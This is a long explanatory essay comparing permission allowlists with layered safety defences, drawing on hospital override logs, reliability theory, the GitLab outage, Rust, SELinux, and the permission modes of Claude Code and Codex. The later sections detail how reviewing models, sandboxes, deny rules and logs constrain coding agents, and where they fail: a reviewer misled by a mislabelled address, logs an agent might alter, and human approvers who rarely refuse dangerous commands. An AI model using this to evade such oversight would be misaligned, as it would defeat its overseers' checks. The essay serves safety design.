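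A logged exception can fail in the same way as this kind of permit, though the permit is not itself an exception. Suppose an engineer lets the agent switch off backups for an hour while she repairs the storage, and records this in a spreadsheet. If the repair overruns, a colleague could approve a large deletion without knowing that there are no backups. The database server doesn't read the spreadsheet, so it will carry out the deletion.

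The enforcement point therefore needs to check for any exception that makes another action dangerous. In this case, the server should refuse large deletions while backups are off. Cullen recommended the physical equivalent, that permit systems include locking off and tagging the valves that isolate equipment, so an operator who hasn't read the permit would still find the valve locked.

### What the log can teach, and what asking costs

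A log that is useless for catching misuse may still help improve the rules. Røstad and Edsberg found that the informative reasons in the hospital log they studied were a starting point for working out how staff could do the same work without an exception. They thought more structured and detailed logging would make this analysis very useful.

The Porto log is a good example of how logged exceptions can reveal a mismatch between a rule and people's work without an accident. Members of the authorised group made only 9% of the attempts to open genetic reports after the change. Just over half of the other users who typed their own reason wrote that they were the patient's doctor and had requested the test. If this was true, the rule was stopping doctors from reading results they had ordered themselves. The hospital couldn't simply change the rule, because it was applying a law, but it could review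 who belonged in the authorised group.

If reviewers keep approving the same exception and it always turns out well, it may be better for the team to replace it with a narrow new permission. Røstad recommended something like this for hospitals, with access that follows the patient's treatment. If the exceptions are mistakes, the team needs to change the practice. Some will remain exceptions because each one requires fresh judgement.

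The number of exceptions is a poor measure of success, since a team can reduce it by loosening the rules. According to Hystad, Sørlandet hospital in southern Norway gave staff wider access than it had wanted, partly because they found frequent overrides cumbersome. In Porto, overrides with a typed reason fell by almost 60% in 2012. Ferreira and colleagues could not tell whether staff needed fewer overrides, had switched to the ready-made reasons, or were getting the information another way, such as from paper documents.

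Making people ask for permission also burdens them in ways the log doesn't record. *Compliance Costs* distinguishes the burden of not being allowed to do something from the burden of finding out what is allowed and showing that you have complied. The second burden falls on everyone, including people whose requests are reasonable. The essay argues that it discourages conscientious people most, because they don't want to be a bother, while pushy people ask anyway. In one of its examples, factory workers need a superior's permission to stop the production line, so safety risks go unreported. Toyota instead lets any worker stop the line.

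Hystad cites two surveys in which some healthcare staff said logging had discouraged them from reading information they needed for their work. In one survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers, 5.1% said they had at least once not read information they should have read, because the system would record it. In another, of 264 staff at Oslo University Hospital, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them reading something they professionally ought to have read. These results are self-reported, and the surveys don't show whether any patient came to harm. But an unread record can lead to a medical accident, so logging can itself create a safety risk.

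*Compliance Costs* suggests replacing some requests with fixed limits, such as a credit card with a spending cap. A person who approves requests may show disappointment when somebody asks for too much, or give in when asked repeatedly, and a fixed limit avoids both problems. A team might let the database agent delete up to 100 production records a day without approval, provided that the server keeps a copy of each. The drawback is that nobody reviews those deletions beforehand, whereas a person who has to approve a request may notice a danger that no one had thought to write a rule about.

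## Is a permission check just one more layer?

Permissions can be too wide or out of date, and people make careless exceptions to them. A critic could fairly object that an allowlist is just another slice in the Swiss cheese model, with its own holes, and that the two designs don't really differ. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a reference model for systems built from AI agents, lists an allowlist of tools as one of six countermeasures to nine threats, and argues that no countermeasure is enough alone. The model covers attackers as well as errors.

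The usual reply is that an allowlist changes what happens to actions nobody foresaw, because the enforcement point refuses them by default. It also means that whoever wants an action must persuade somebody to permit it, whereas a blocklist leaves it to an engineer who is worried about the action to persuade colleagues to forbid it. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already work under a similar rule, since they must produce a safety case, a structured argument that their product is safe enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this as putting the burden of proof on the developer. It also calls defence in depth helpful for managing AI risks, so a team can demand an argument for each permission and still use several layers.

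Both sides can find support in the database example. Suppose the administrator who sets up the agent's account copies the address mislabelled "test" from the configuration file, and so gives the account rights on the production database. The agent reads the same file and sends its deletion command to that address. The server confirms that the account has the necessary rights and deletes the customer records. The permission check has then failed for the same reason as the other layers, the wrong label in the file.

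Now suppose the administrator got the address right, but an update to the database software adds a command that archives old records by removing them from the live tables. The command filter has no pattern for it, and the second model may well classify archiving as harmless. The server still refuses the command in production because the account has no rights there.

The critic is right that a permission check can fail and that a team should include it when measuring the joint miss rate. But the check's gaps are much easier to find. An administrator can print the account's rights and see everything it could damage, but nobody can list all the commands that the filter misses or that the second model would wrongly approve. This advantage disappears if the agent can get at production some other way. *The AAM/5C Model* rates control over actions as strong protection, but only for limiting how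 far an agent can reach, and only if every action passes through the check. The rating doesn't cover misuse within those limits.

The burden-of-proof argument works only if someone insists on a proper justification. The Norwegian hospitals' software required staff to enter a reason for an override, but it accepted a single character.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple check

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, worked out how much a team gains when one layer is simple enough to have no faults. Their example was Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. Its engineers had to show only that it would fail no more than once in every 1,000 times the reactor needed to shut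 down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so someone could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby describe B as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no fault that would ever make it fail. Let pA be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and pB the probability that B is imperfect. Then

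P(both fail) ≤ pA × pB.

The proof is short:

1. A perfect B never fails, so both systems can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is then the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is either perfect or imperfect, and this doesn't change from one demand to the next. If we already know pA, learning that B is imperfect tells us nothing about whether A will fail this time, so we can multiply the two probabilities.

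If A fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1 in 100 chance that B is imperfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000.

Littlewood and Rushby's bound differs from the multiplication rule that Knight and Leveson's experiment discredited, because pB is the probability that B is imperfect, not B's failure rate. If B were an ordinary layer that failed on 1 demand in 100, its failures might include every demand on which A fails, and both would then fail on 1 in 1,000, not the 1 in 100,000 obtained by multiplying their failure rates. Hard cases can't invalidate the bound, because the second step already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand on which A fails.

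The figure of 1 in 100,000 is an average over two possibilities. There is a 99% chance that B is perfect and the pair never fails, and a 1% chance that B is flawed and the pair fails on as many as 1 demand in 1,000. If a team has built a flawed check, running the system for longer won't bring its failure rate to the average.

Littlewood and Rushby also allow for faults that affect both systems, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. If C is the probability of such a fault, the bound becomes

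C + (1 − C) × pA × pB.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C, which doubles the bound to about 2 in 100,000. In the database example, A is the agent and B is the server's permission check. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a wrong label has misled both the agent and the administrator, the bound rises to about 101 in 100,000, and improving the check barely lowers it.

A team can estimate pA by testing the system on realistic cases, but pB expresses how strongly assessors believe in B after studying its design, tests and any mathematical proofs about it. Littlewood and Rushby chose a deliberately conservative figure of 1 in 100 and admitted that nobody had experience of estimating such a probability. Assessors' doubts about A and B may also be connected, so Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*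 develops a rule that doesn't assume they are independent. Littlewood and Rushby put the rule as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". For example, an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for pB, can be 85% sure that the pair fails on fewer than 1 demand in 100 million.

### A perfect program with the wrong policy

A checking program can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that "a perfect monitor is only as good as the properties that it monitors". On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The designers of a monitor on the aircraft had given it a bad rule, which treated any reported roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor followed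 its rule and triggered an automatic reset. The reset blanked the pilots' instrument displays for a while during the recovery.

They also argue that the claim of perfection should not cover the policy. A rule about roll rates works well in some situations and badly in others, so we have to judge it by how often it fails, as we would an ordinary layer. This largely settles the dispute over whether a permission check is just one more layer. The program that enforces permissions may be simple enough for Littlewood and Rushby's bound to apply, but the policy it enforces can fail at the same time as the other layers.

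Littlewood and Rushby advise taking the policy from the safety case, which describes what must be true for the whole system to be safe. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 on its way to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor watched for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think a check on fuel distribution could have raised the alarm much earlier. For the database, a rule that every deleted customer record must have a copy elsewhere is closer to what the team cares about than a rule against certain words in a command.

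### A simple controller that takes over

A system that has to keep moving needs something else to do when a permission check refuses a command. In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the complex one is about to make the system unsafe.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting a list. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, remove or change any. Another verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the engineers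 replace the fast program with a person.

Software often can't check whether a steering command is correct in this way, but it may be able to check whether the simple controller could still recover the aircraft afterwards. Sha's rule is to reject any command that might make recovery impossible and accept all others without proof that they are correct. He cites the Boeing 777, which had a new, sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary controller based on the Boeing 747's control laws, which had been in service for over 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the limits that the older design could handle.

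The backup can be very basic. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a preset roll and pull.

Simplex is a permission-based design that permits states of the system instead of individual actions, so nobody has to list every acceptable steering command. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, describes the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, in similar terms. Its safe states are a small part of all the states it could physically be in, and if it approaches the boundary of those safe states, protective equipment may shut off the beam or discharge the magnets. Sakharov adds that the route between two safe states must also be safe. A rule about states could also stop the agent that overwrites every good backup, if the software can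 recognise a good one.

The people who draw the boundary can still get it wrong. When an electrical fault damaged the collider in September 2008, helium escaped much faster than in the worst accident considered credible in an earlier risk analysis.

The guarantee also has conditions. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), a Simplex system is certain to stay safe only if the simple controller and the switching program both run correctly, and the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three run on one computer, a crash could therefore disable them together. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes one of these conditions by showing that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, which lets engineers use neural networks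 for both controllers. More recently, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) uses Simplex as the basis for protecting machines with learned components during operation.

### One strong layer or many weak ones?

Both Simplex and the possibly perfect check depend on concentrating effort on one simple component. In October 2025, OscarD asked when that is better than building many layers. He argues that layers draw on the same limited resources, so a small team may achieve more by working on only one. Each extra layer also makes the defence harder to think about, which increases the chance of a mistake in the safety case. But he accepts that returns usually diminish as a team puts more work into one layer, and that people are bad at proving real systems safe, which is a good reason to build more than one.

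A commenter called zeshen objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because even an excellent one may fail. They don't treat defence in depth as a choice between many leaky barriers and one good one, zeshen argued, and it doesn't excuse building weak ones. OscarD replied that a limited budget still forces teams to choose. Zeshen seems right about what the principle means, and OscarD about the decision most teams face.

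Dung and Mai compare their ten techniques, which each fail 1 time in 10, with a single technique that fails 1 time in 100. The ten lose their advantage if a common cause defeats them all 1 time in 100, which is only a tenth of each technique's failures. On Yang's stricter count, his four AI judges all missed the same 3.4% of dangerous actions, so a single layer that missed 1% would have done better than the four combined.

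Foo's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, reports that spreading resources over diverse components can make a system either more or less reliable. In Sha's view, a simple and reliable core for the critical functions matters most. A team with such a core can still put other layers around it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend this kind of defence in depth for AI, with simpler systems guarding the AI components so that people need to trust the AI as little as possible.

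### Which features of a task decide the matter?

A strong permission check is possible only if somebody can list the actions the system needs, or at least the states it must stay in. This is fairly easy for clearing a test database, but much harder for a general-purpose agent that might do any job a person does at a computer. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, point out that it isn't easy to specify what counts as correct for such an agent, or to check for it. The guard may then have to use AI itself, which makes it implausible to claim that the guard is perfect, so the team would still have to measure how often the agent and the guard fail together.

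The check must also be able to refuse safely. Littlewood and Rushby consider their two-channel design most suitable for systems with a safe state, and they count false alarms as a risk that the monitor introduces. If a false alarm only sends the pilots to a troubleshooting procedure, a modest claim of perfection is enough. If it could cause a disaster, assessors may need to believe that the chance of a fault causing false alarms is as low as 1 in a million. Littlewood and Rushby thought a monitor was probably the wrong design for Flight 903.

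The joint miss rate needs to be lower when people can't undo the harm. A team can tolerate a miss that wastes an hour's work and learn from it, but not one that destroys the only copy of its customer records. Reversible harm may also become permanent if nobody notices it until the backups have expired.

| Task | Can somebody list what is needed? | Is refusal safe? | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
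| Clearing a test database | Yes | Yes | Usually, if there is a backup |
| Moving a train | Yes | Usually, because the train stops | No |
| Driving a car in traffic | Only in part | No | No |
| Editing a shared document | Only in part | Yes | Yes, if it keeps old versions |
| General work at a computer | No | Usually | Sometimes |

The last task is the most awkward because the answers vary by action. But a team can often identify actions that are irreversible and safe to refuse, such as deleting a database. It can put those behind a strict permission check and use layered defences for the rest.

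## How have the two designs worked in ordinary software?

On 31 January 2017 an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted much of the live database behind GitLab.com. The company had four procedures for copying or restoring its data. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains why none of them offered a quick way to recover it. As in the database example, a reasonable command went to the wrong place, although here a person sent it rather than an autonomous system.

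### How GitLab lost its database

GitLab.com had a primary database server, which handled all the traffic, and a secondary, which kept an up-to-date copy and could take over if the primary failed. That evening a surge in load made the secondary fall behind. The primary discarded its records of recent changes before the secondary had copied them, so the engineers had to rebuild the secondary by hand, emptying its data directory and copying everything from the primary.

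The engineers emptied the directory, but the copying program hung without any useful message. They changed a setting on the primary, then found that the database would not restart because another setting had been far too high for almost a year. They corrected that too, but the copying program still did nothing visible. It was waiting for the primary to start sending data, which is normal, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the program's documentation made this clear.

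At about 23:30 UTC one engineer suspected that files left over from the earlier attempts were in the way, and emptied the directory again, this time on the primary. The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB of data.

| Recovery procedure | Why it didn't provide a quick recovery | When the hole opened |
|---|---|---|
| Copy on the secondary server | The engineers had just emptied it | That evening |
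| Daily backup to Amazon's cloud storage | The storage was empty, because the backup program stopped with an error | Before the accident |
| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | GitLab had not switched them on for its database servers | Before the accident |
| Daily snapshot for the staging environment, where engineers test changes | It worked, but it was on slow disks and GitLab had not designed it for recovery | Before the accident |

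GitLab's daily database backups failed, and so did the email warnings about them. GitLab's software selected which version of the backup program to run by checking the database's files. The backup ran on a different server that had no such files, so the software defaulted to version 9.2, which could not back up a version 9.6 database. Each failure triggered a warning email, but the receiving mail system rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication, so nobody knew that the backups were failing.

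GitLab recovered from an extra snapshot that an engineer happened to have taken about six hours before the deletion, for a test unrelated to backups. Copying the data back from the slow staging disks took around 18 hours, and the site was down for about that long. GitLab lost some six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts or more. With only the scheduled snapshot, it would have lost almost 24 hours. The code in its customers' repositories survived because GitLab stored it separately.

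The wipe was an active failure, while the wrong program version, the rejected emails and the missing Azure snapshots were latent conditions. GitLab found that nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for them, so the wrong version and the rejected emails went unnoticed. One trial restoration would have exposed both the empty storage and the missing warnings. The Azure snapshots were off because the company assumed that its other backups were good enough, when the backup storage was in fact empty.

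The secondary server failed for a different reason. The engineer was emptying a data directory only because the secondary had broken down, so people were most likely to type the dangerous command when the standby copy was useless. Multiplying the chance of a mistaken deletion by the chance that the secondary was out of order would have badly underestimated the chance of both happening at once.

Afterwards GitLab planned hourly snapshots, monitoring and automatic tests for its backups, a named owner for the safety of its data, and a clearer display of which server an engineer was using. It chose these measures over preventing engineers from running certain commands. It argued that a safer version of the deletion command would protect only against that one mistake, not against disk corruption or the many other ways to lose data.

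GitLab was right that a good backup repairs damage from almost any cause, but it could have had a permission check as well. A check that blocked anyone from emptying the data directory of a server acting as the primary without a logged exception would have stopped the accident. It would rarely have got in the way, because hardly anyone needs to do this. The check would have had to cover the deletion specifically, since the engineers had good reason to change settings on the primary that evening.

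### How Rust marks its exceptions

In C and C++, older programming languages that many operating systems depend on, nothing stops a program from writing an eleventh number into a space reserved for ten. The extra number overwrites whatever is stored next to that space in memory. The program may then crash or carry on with corrupted data. Most of the available figures count security vulnerabilities because attackers can sometimes exploit these programming mistakes, but the mistakes can also do harm without an attacker.

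Rust is a newer language whose compiler accepts only code it can show to be free of such errors. For example, it rejects a program if one part could keep using data after another part has released the memory. When the compiler can't determine in advance whether, say, a list will have an eleventh item, it adds a check that stops the program if the item is missing. Sarnacki (2026), a software developer, notes in *Memory Safety Absolutists* that the compiler sometimes rejects a program that would have been safe. An allowlist can likewise block actions that would have been safe.

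Operating systems can't avoid risky code, because they have to control hardware and work with components written in other languages. Programmers using Rust put such code in a block marked "unsafe". Inside the block, the compiler permits a few extra operations, such as using a memory address it can't verify, but still applies most of its other checks. Anyone can find every such block by searching the program for that word.

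An unsafe block meets several of the conditions for a deliberate exception. It is narrow, programmers by convention write a comment explaining why it is sound, and the project's change history normally shows who added it. But it doesn't expire, and the compiler can't check the comment.

One such comment was wrong in a driver for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68260 kernel* (2025) describes an unsafe block that removed an item from a list. According to the comment above it, the item could be only in that list or in no list. But another function moved items to a temporary list and then released the lock that kept other parts of the driver away, so two parts of the driver could alter the same item at once. This corrupted memory and crashed the machine. A reviewer who searched for "unsafe" would have found the right line, but the comment was persuasive,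 and the reviewer would have needed to understand the other function to see that it was false.

According to It's FOSS's *The First Rust CVE in Linux Kernel Only Makes Your System Crash*, the announcement came alongside more than 150 vulnerabilities in C code. That comparison means little by itself, because the kernel contains far more C than Rust. The flaw may also do more than cause crashes. OSV's *CVE-2025-68260* (2025) lists a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which is based on the assumption that the flaw could also expose or alter data.

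A program that contains no exceptions can still depend on code that does, so a team that searches only its own program will miss them. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, November 2026) reports that a Microsoft team found errors in the unsafe code on which Rust's standard library relies. Some of these errors could affect a program written entirely in safe Rust. The faulty code relied on other code not to stop unexpectedly, on users' components to be correct, or on the underlying system.

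### What happened when Android changed languages

Around 2019 Google's Android team began to prefer memory-safe languages for new code, while leaving most of the old code in place. Memory-safety flaws made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year and 24% in 2024, according to Google (2024). *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share fell below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024), so the share did not fall simply because other flaws became more common.

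Vander Stoep also reports that engineers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is about 1,000 per million lines.

One flaw is too few to estimate a rate precisely. If flaws turn up at random, finding one is consistent with a true average as high as about 5.6 in that much code (the top of a 95% confidence interval), or 1.1 per million lines. That would still be about 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

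The exceptions, Rust's unsafe blocks, have had few known vulnerabilities so far. They contain about 4% of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines. If those lines were as prone to flaws as C and C++, they would contain around 200 vulnerabilities. Some may still be undiscovered, but there would have to be a great many for unsafe Rust to match the rate in C and C++. Vander Stoep suggests that programmers examine unsafe blocks more closely and that keeping them small makes them easier to reason about.

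#### What the figures can't separate

The language was not the only difference between the two bodies of code. Old code usually has fewer flaws than new code, because people have had time to find and fix them. Google models this with an exponential decay, in which the share of flaws that remains after *t* years is

e^(−t/λ),

where λ is the average lifetime of a flaw. With the 2.5 years that Google used in its simulation, five-year-old code keeps e^(−2), or 13.5%, of its original flaws, so its density is 7.4 times lower than that of new code. Longer lifetimes from an independent study make it 3.4 times lower. On this account the youth of the Rust code should count against it. On the other hand, people have had less time to search it, and Vander Stoep doesn't specify how many years of searching the C and C++ figure covers.

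Differences in developers' skill are also hard to rule out. Vander Stoep notes that many developers write both languages, but he uses this to support his comparison of their speed, not of the number of flaws they leave. Android's engineers may also have chosen Rust for components that differed from the old ones in other ways. These differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of several hundred, but they are a good reason not to rely on the exact ratio.

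The fall in Android's total is even harder to credit to one design. Google was also making its old code safer at the time, and thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted. Safe languages kept out most new flaws, but old flaws lasted until engineers found and fixed them, so their decay depended on the older layers.

#### The older layers

Google describes three generations of earlier defences. Engineers first fixed flaws as people reported them, then added protections that make a flaw harder to exploit while the program runs. Later they searched for flaws in advance, for example by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs. Google built many of the tools for this and credits all three generations with improvements. But the protections that run with the program use resources on every device, somebody has to sort through what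 the fuzzers find, and people still discover flaws in heavily fuzzed code. Even with all these layers available, memory safety flaws accounted for three-quarters of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019.

They remain necessary for code that nobody has replaced. Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026) reports that the worst of the 216 flaws Google fixed in November 2026 was a memory error in C++ code with a 2017 copyright notice.

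The older layers also caught the one mistake in Android's Rust code, a buffer overflow in the image library CrabbyAVIF. Scudo, which allocates memory in Android, leaves forbidden zones around some blocks of memory, so the program crashed when it ran past the end of its block instead of silently overwriting the memory next to it. This made the flaw impossible to exploit and helped engineers find it before any public release. The crash report did not identify the overflow as the cause, which slowed the engineers down, and Google has since corrected the report. Scudo is Android's default, but phone makers can still replace it, so other companies' phones might have lacked this protection.

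Rust's stricter rules do not appear to have slowed Android's programmers down. According to Google, Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and engineers rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. The compiler rejects a program before anyone runs it, so a rejection takes up only the programmer's time.

Some critics would allow no exceptions. Sarnacki describes Fil-C, which compiles existing C and C++ code so that the program stops whenever it tries to use memory it shouldn't. Supporters call this safer than Rust because no "unsafe" block can bypass it. That may be true of memory, but stopping a program while it is steering a car could cause an accident.

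### Permissions learned from logs

SELinux, a security system built into Linux, makes a similar decision every time a running program tries to use a file or a network connection. It labels programs and files, and refuses any use that its policy doesn't list. Writing a complete policy takes a lot of work because even a small program opens many files that the program's author never thought about.

Administrators therefore often begin in permissive mode, in which SELinux logs the actions the policy would refuse but still allows them. They use the log to add missing permissions and then switch to enforcing mode, in which SELinux blocks the actions the policy refuses. This is a sensible way to find out what a new policy would break, but it offers no protection until the administrator switches modes.

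The manual page *audit2allow* (Srivastava and Walsh, 2010) describes a program that reads the logged refusals and generates rules that might have allowed those actions. In its example, the new rule lets an application read every file with the general label for configuration files, even if the application requested only one. The manual warns against "blindly implementing" such broad suggestions. Red Hat's *Allowing Access* recommends the tool only when neither correcting a file's label nor switching on one of SELinux's ready-made options has solved the problem.

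Suppose the team in the database example lets its agent run for 30 days with logging only, then permits everything the agent did. If the wrong label led the agent to clear a production table during that month, the new policy will let it do so again, even though nobody decided that it should. The log shows what the agent did, but not whether anyone wanted it.

The policy will also lack permissions for rare but necessary actions. If the agent needs to restore a backup once every 90 days on average, the chance that it doesn't do so in a 30-day log is

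e^(−30/90) ≈ 72%.

Logging for 180 days would cut this to about 14%, but it would give the agent six times as long to make mistakes that the policy would then permit. Someone who knows what the agent is for has to read the proposed rules, remove the mistakes and add anything missing from the log.

### Cloud permissions that nobody uses

Developers who write permissions by hand tend to grant far too many. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, examined 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs small pieces of code on demand. They worked out what each application needed by analysing its code, partly because logs miss code that hasn't run. The median application had 9 permissions and needed 1. By their count, 47.7% of the applications had more than they needed.

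Their main concern is attackers, but excess permissions also make accidents worse. One task-management application had five functions, each of which needed a single permission. The developer had given all five the same six permissions, so an error in the function that lists tasks could have deleted the tasks. Across the whole collection, 41.3% of applications had permission to delete data, though some needed it.

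Most of the excess permissions are associated with two shortcuts. Almost nine in ten applications used one set of permissions for all their functions, and 23.3% used a wildcard, a symbol that grants every operation whose name fits a pattern. Applications with wildcards had an average of 2,878 permissions, compared with about 15 for the rest. Some developers also left in permissions for tools they used only to install the software, or for features that the code never used.

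These are public projects with at least ten "stars" from users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Some may be demonstrations that nobody relies on, so companies' private systems could be better or worse. The analysis can also miss a permission the code needs when the code contacts Amazon's services indirectly, which makes the excess look larger than it is. This caused the one genuine failure that Yeboah-Duako and Datta found when they ran a few of the applications with reduced permissions.

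Permissions can also grow without the developer doing anything. Amazon maintains ready-made sets of permissions, and in December 2021 it accidentally added permission to read stored files to a set meant to allow access only to descriptions of those files. A team that uses such a set has to check it again whenever the provider changes it.

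## How are permissions and layers built for AI agents?

Permissions are harder to write for a coding agent than for a cloud application, because the same agent may correct a spelling mistake in one session and reorganise a database in the next. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex therefore combine fixed permissions with checks that depend on judgement.

### One command, from the model to its effect

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to clear the test database, but the configuration file still lists the production database's address under the name "test". The model proposes a shell command that would delete every table in the production database.

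The model can act only through the tools the program gives it, such as a file editor and a shell. According to Anthropic, a deny rule that names a whole tool hides that tool from the model. A team could remove the shell this way, but a coding agent isn't much use without one.

Claude Code next runs any hooks, small programs the team has written to inspect proposed actions. A hook can reject the command, but Anthropic notes that a hook's approval doesn't override the deny and ask rules, which Claude Code checks next. If no rule mentions the command, the result depends on the session's mode, according to Anthropic's documentation.

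| Mode | What happens to a risky command that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual | It waits for a person |
| Auto | A reviewing model decides |
| Don't ask | Claude Code refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | It runs, apart from a few especially dangerous commands |

One setting can switch the program from an allowlist to something close to a blocklist. Recent versions start interactive sessions in auto mode.

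In auto mode, the reviewing model receives the developer's messages and the proposed command, but not the contents of the files that the agent has read. It may detect a mismatch with the request if the command contains an address with the word "production" in it, but it can't if the command refers to that address only by its label, "test".

If the team has switched on the sandbox, the operating system limits which files and network addresses the command can reach once it runs. A fixed list of allowed addresses that leaves out production would keep the command from reaching production, even if the reviewing model had approved it.

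The database server then checks the agent's credentials, as in the earlier example. Auto mode's default rules let the agent read passwords from a project's settings file and use them with the service they belong to. So a team that wants its credentials to work as a permission must keep the production password out of that file.

Finally, a log records what happened. According to OpenAI (2026), Codex can send records of the developer's prompts, approval decisions, tool results and allowed or refused network connections to a central log. Claude Code also keeps transcripts on the developer's computer. In auto mode, the reviewing model blocks attempts to change them, so their accuracy depends partly on that model's judgement.

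| Safeguard | Permission or layer? | Could the acting model ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the conversation or a project file | Layer | Yes |
| Tool list | Permission | No |
| Deny rule for certain commands | Layer, because it works as a blocklist | No, but the rule may miss a command written differently |
| Allow rules in "don't ask" mode | Permission | No |
| Reviewing model | Layer | No, but the reviewer can misjudge the command |
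| Human approver | Layer | No, but the person may not read the request |
| Sandbox | Permission | No, because the operating system enforces it |
| Credentials | Permission | No, unless it can find a broader credential |
| Log | Neither, because it stops nothing | It may be able to alter a log on the same machine |

If a developer tells Claude Code "don't push", meaning don't upload its changes, the reviewing model will block attempts to upload them. But the model has to find that instruction in the conversation each time, and the instruction can be lost when the program shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a firm guarantee.

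OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that limits what Codex can do and an approval policy that determines when it must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files in the project folder but can't use the network. It works freely within those limits and needs approval to go beyond them. In the version that runs on OpenAI's computers, passwords are available during project setup, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts work.

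Most actions stay inside the sandbox and run without anyone reviewing them first. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed inside it. If the only copy of some results is in the project folder, Codex can delete it without asking. But Codex makes the folder's stored version history read-only, so a developer could recover anything already saved in that history.

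#### How wide are the exceptions?

When Codex's reviewing model blocks an action, the developer can approve that exact action for one retry. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the retry still goes to the reviewer, which may block it again. Claude Code's auto mode is similarly strict about permission given in conversation. The developer has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action.

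Claude Code's manual mode also has a "Yes, and don't ask again" option. For shell commands, this saves a rule that applies to every later session in the same project. The rule has no expiry date and the developer doesn't have to give a reason for it, so it is a standing permission rather than an exception. The developer may create it mainly to get rid of a prompt.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve requests repeatedly tend to pay less attention to them, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue." Claude Code's users accepted 93% of requests in an earlier count and 97% in the count Anthropic published in August 2026, but neither figure measures how many dangerous requests people approve.

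Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous approval requests. A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command, whereas auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

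These testers would have added very little to the reviewing model. The model allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Requiring both to approve would have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the model's, they would have caught about 16.

Real developers may do better than the testers, who were not risking their own work. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But these two factors seem unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

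Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

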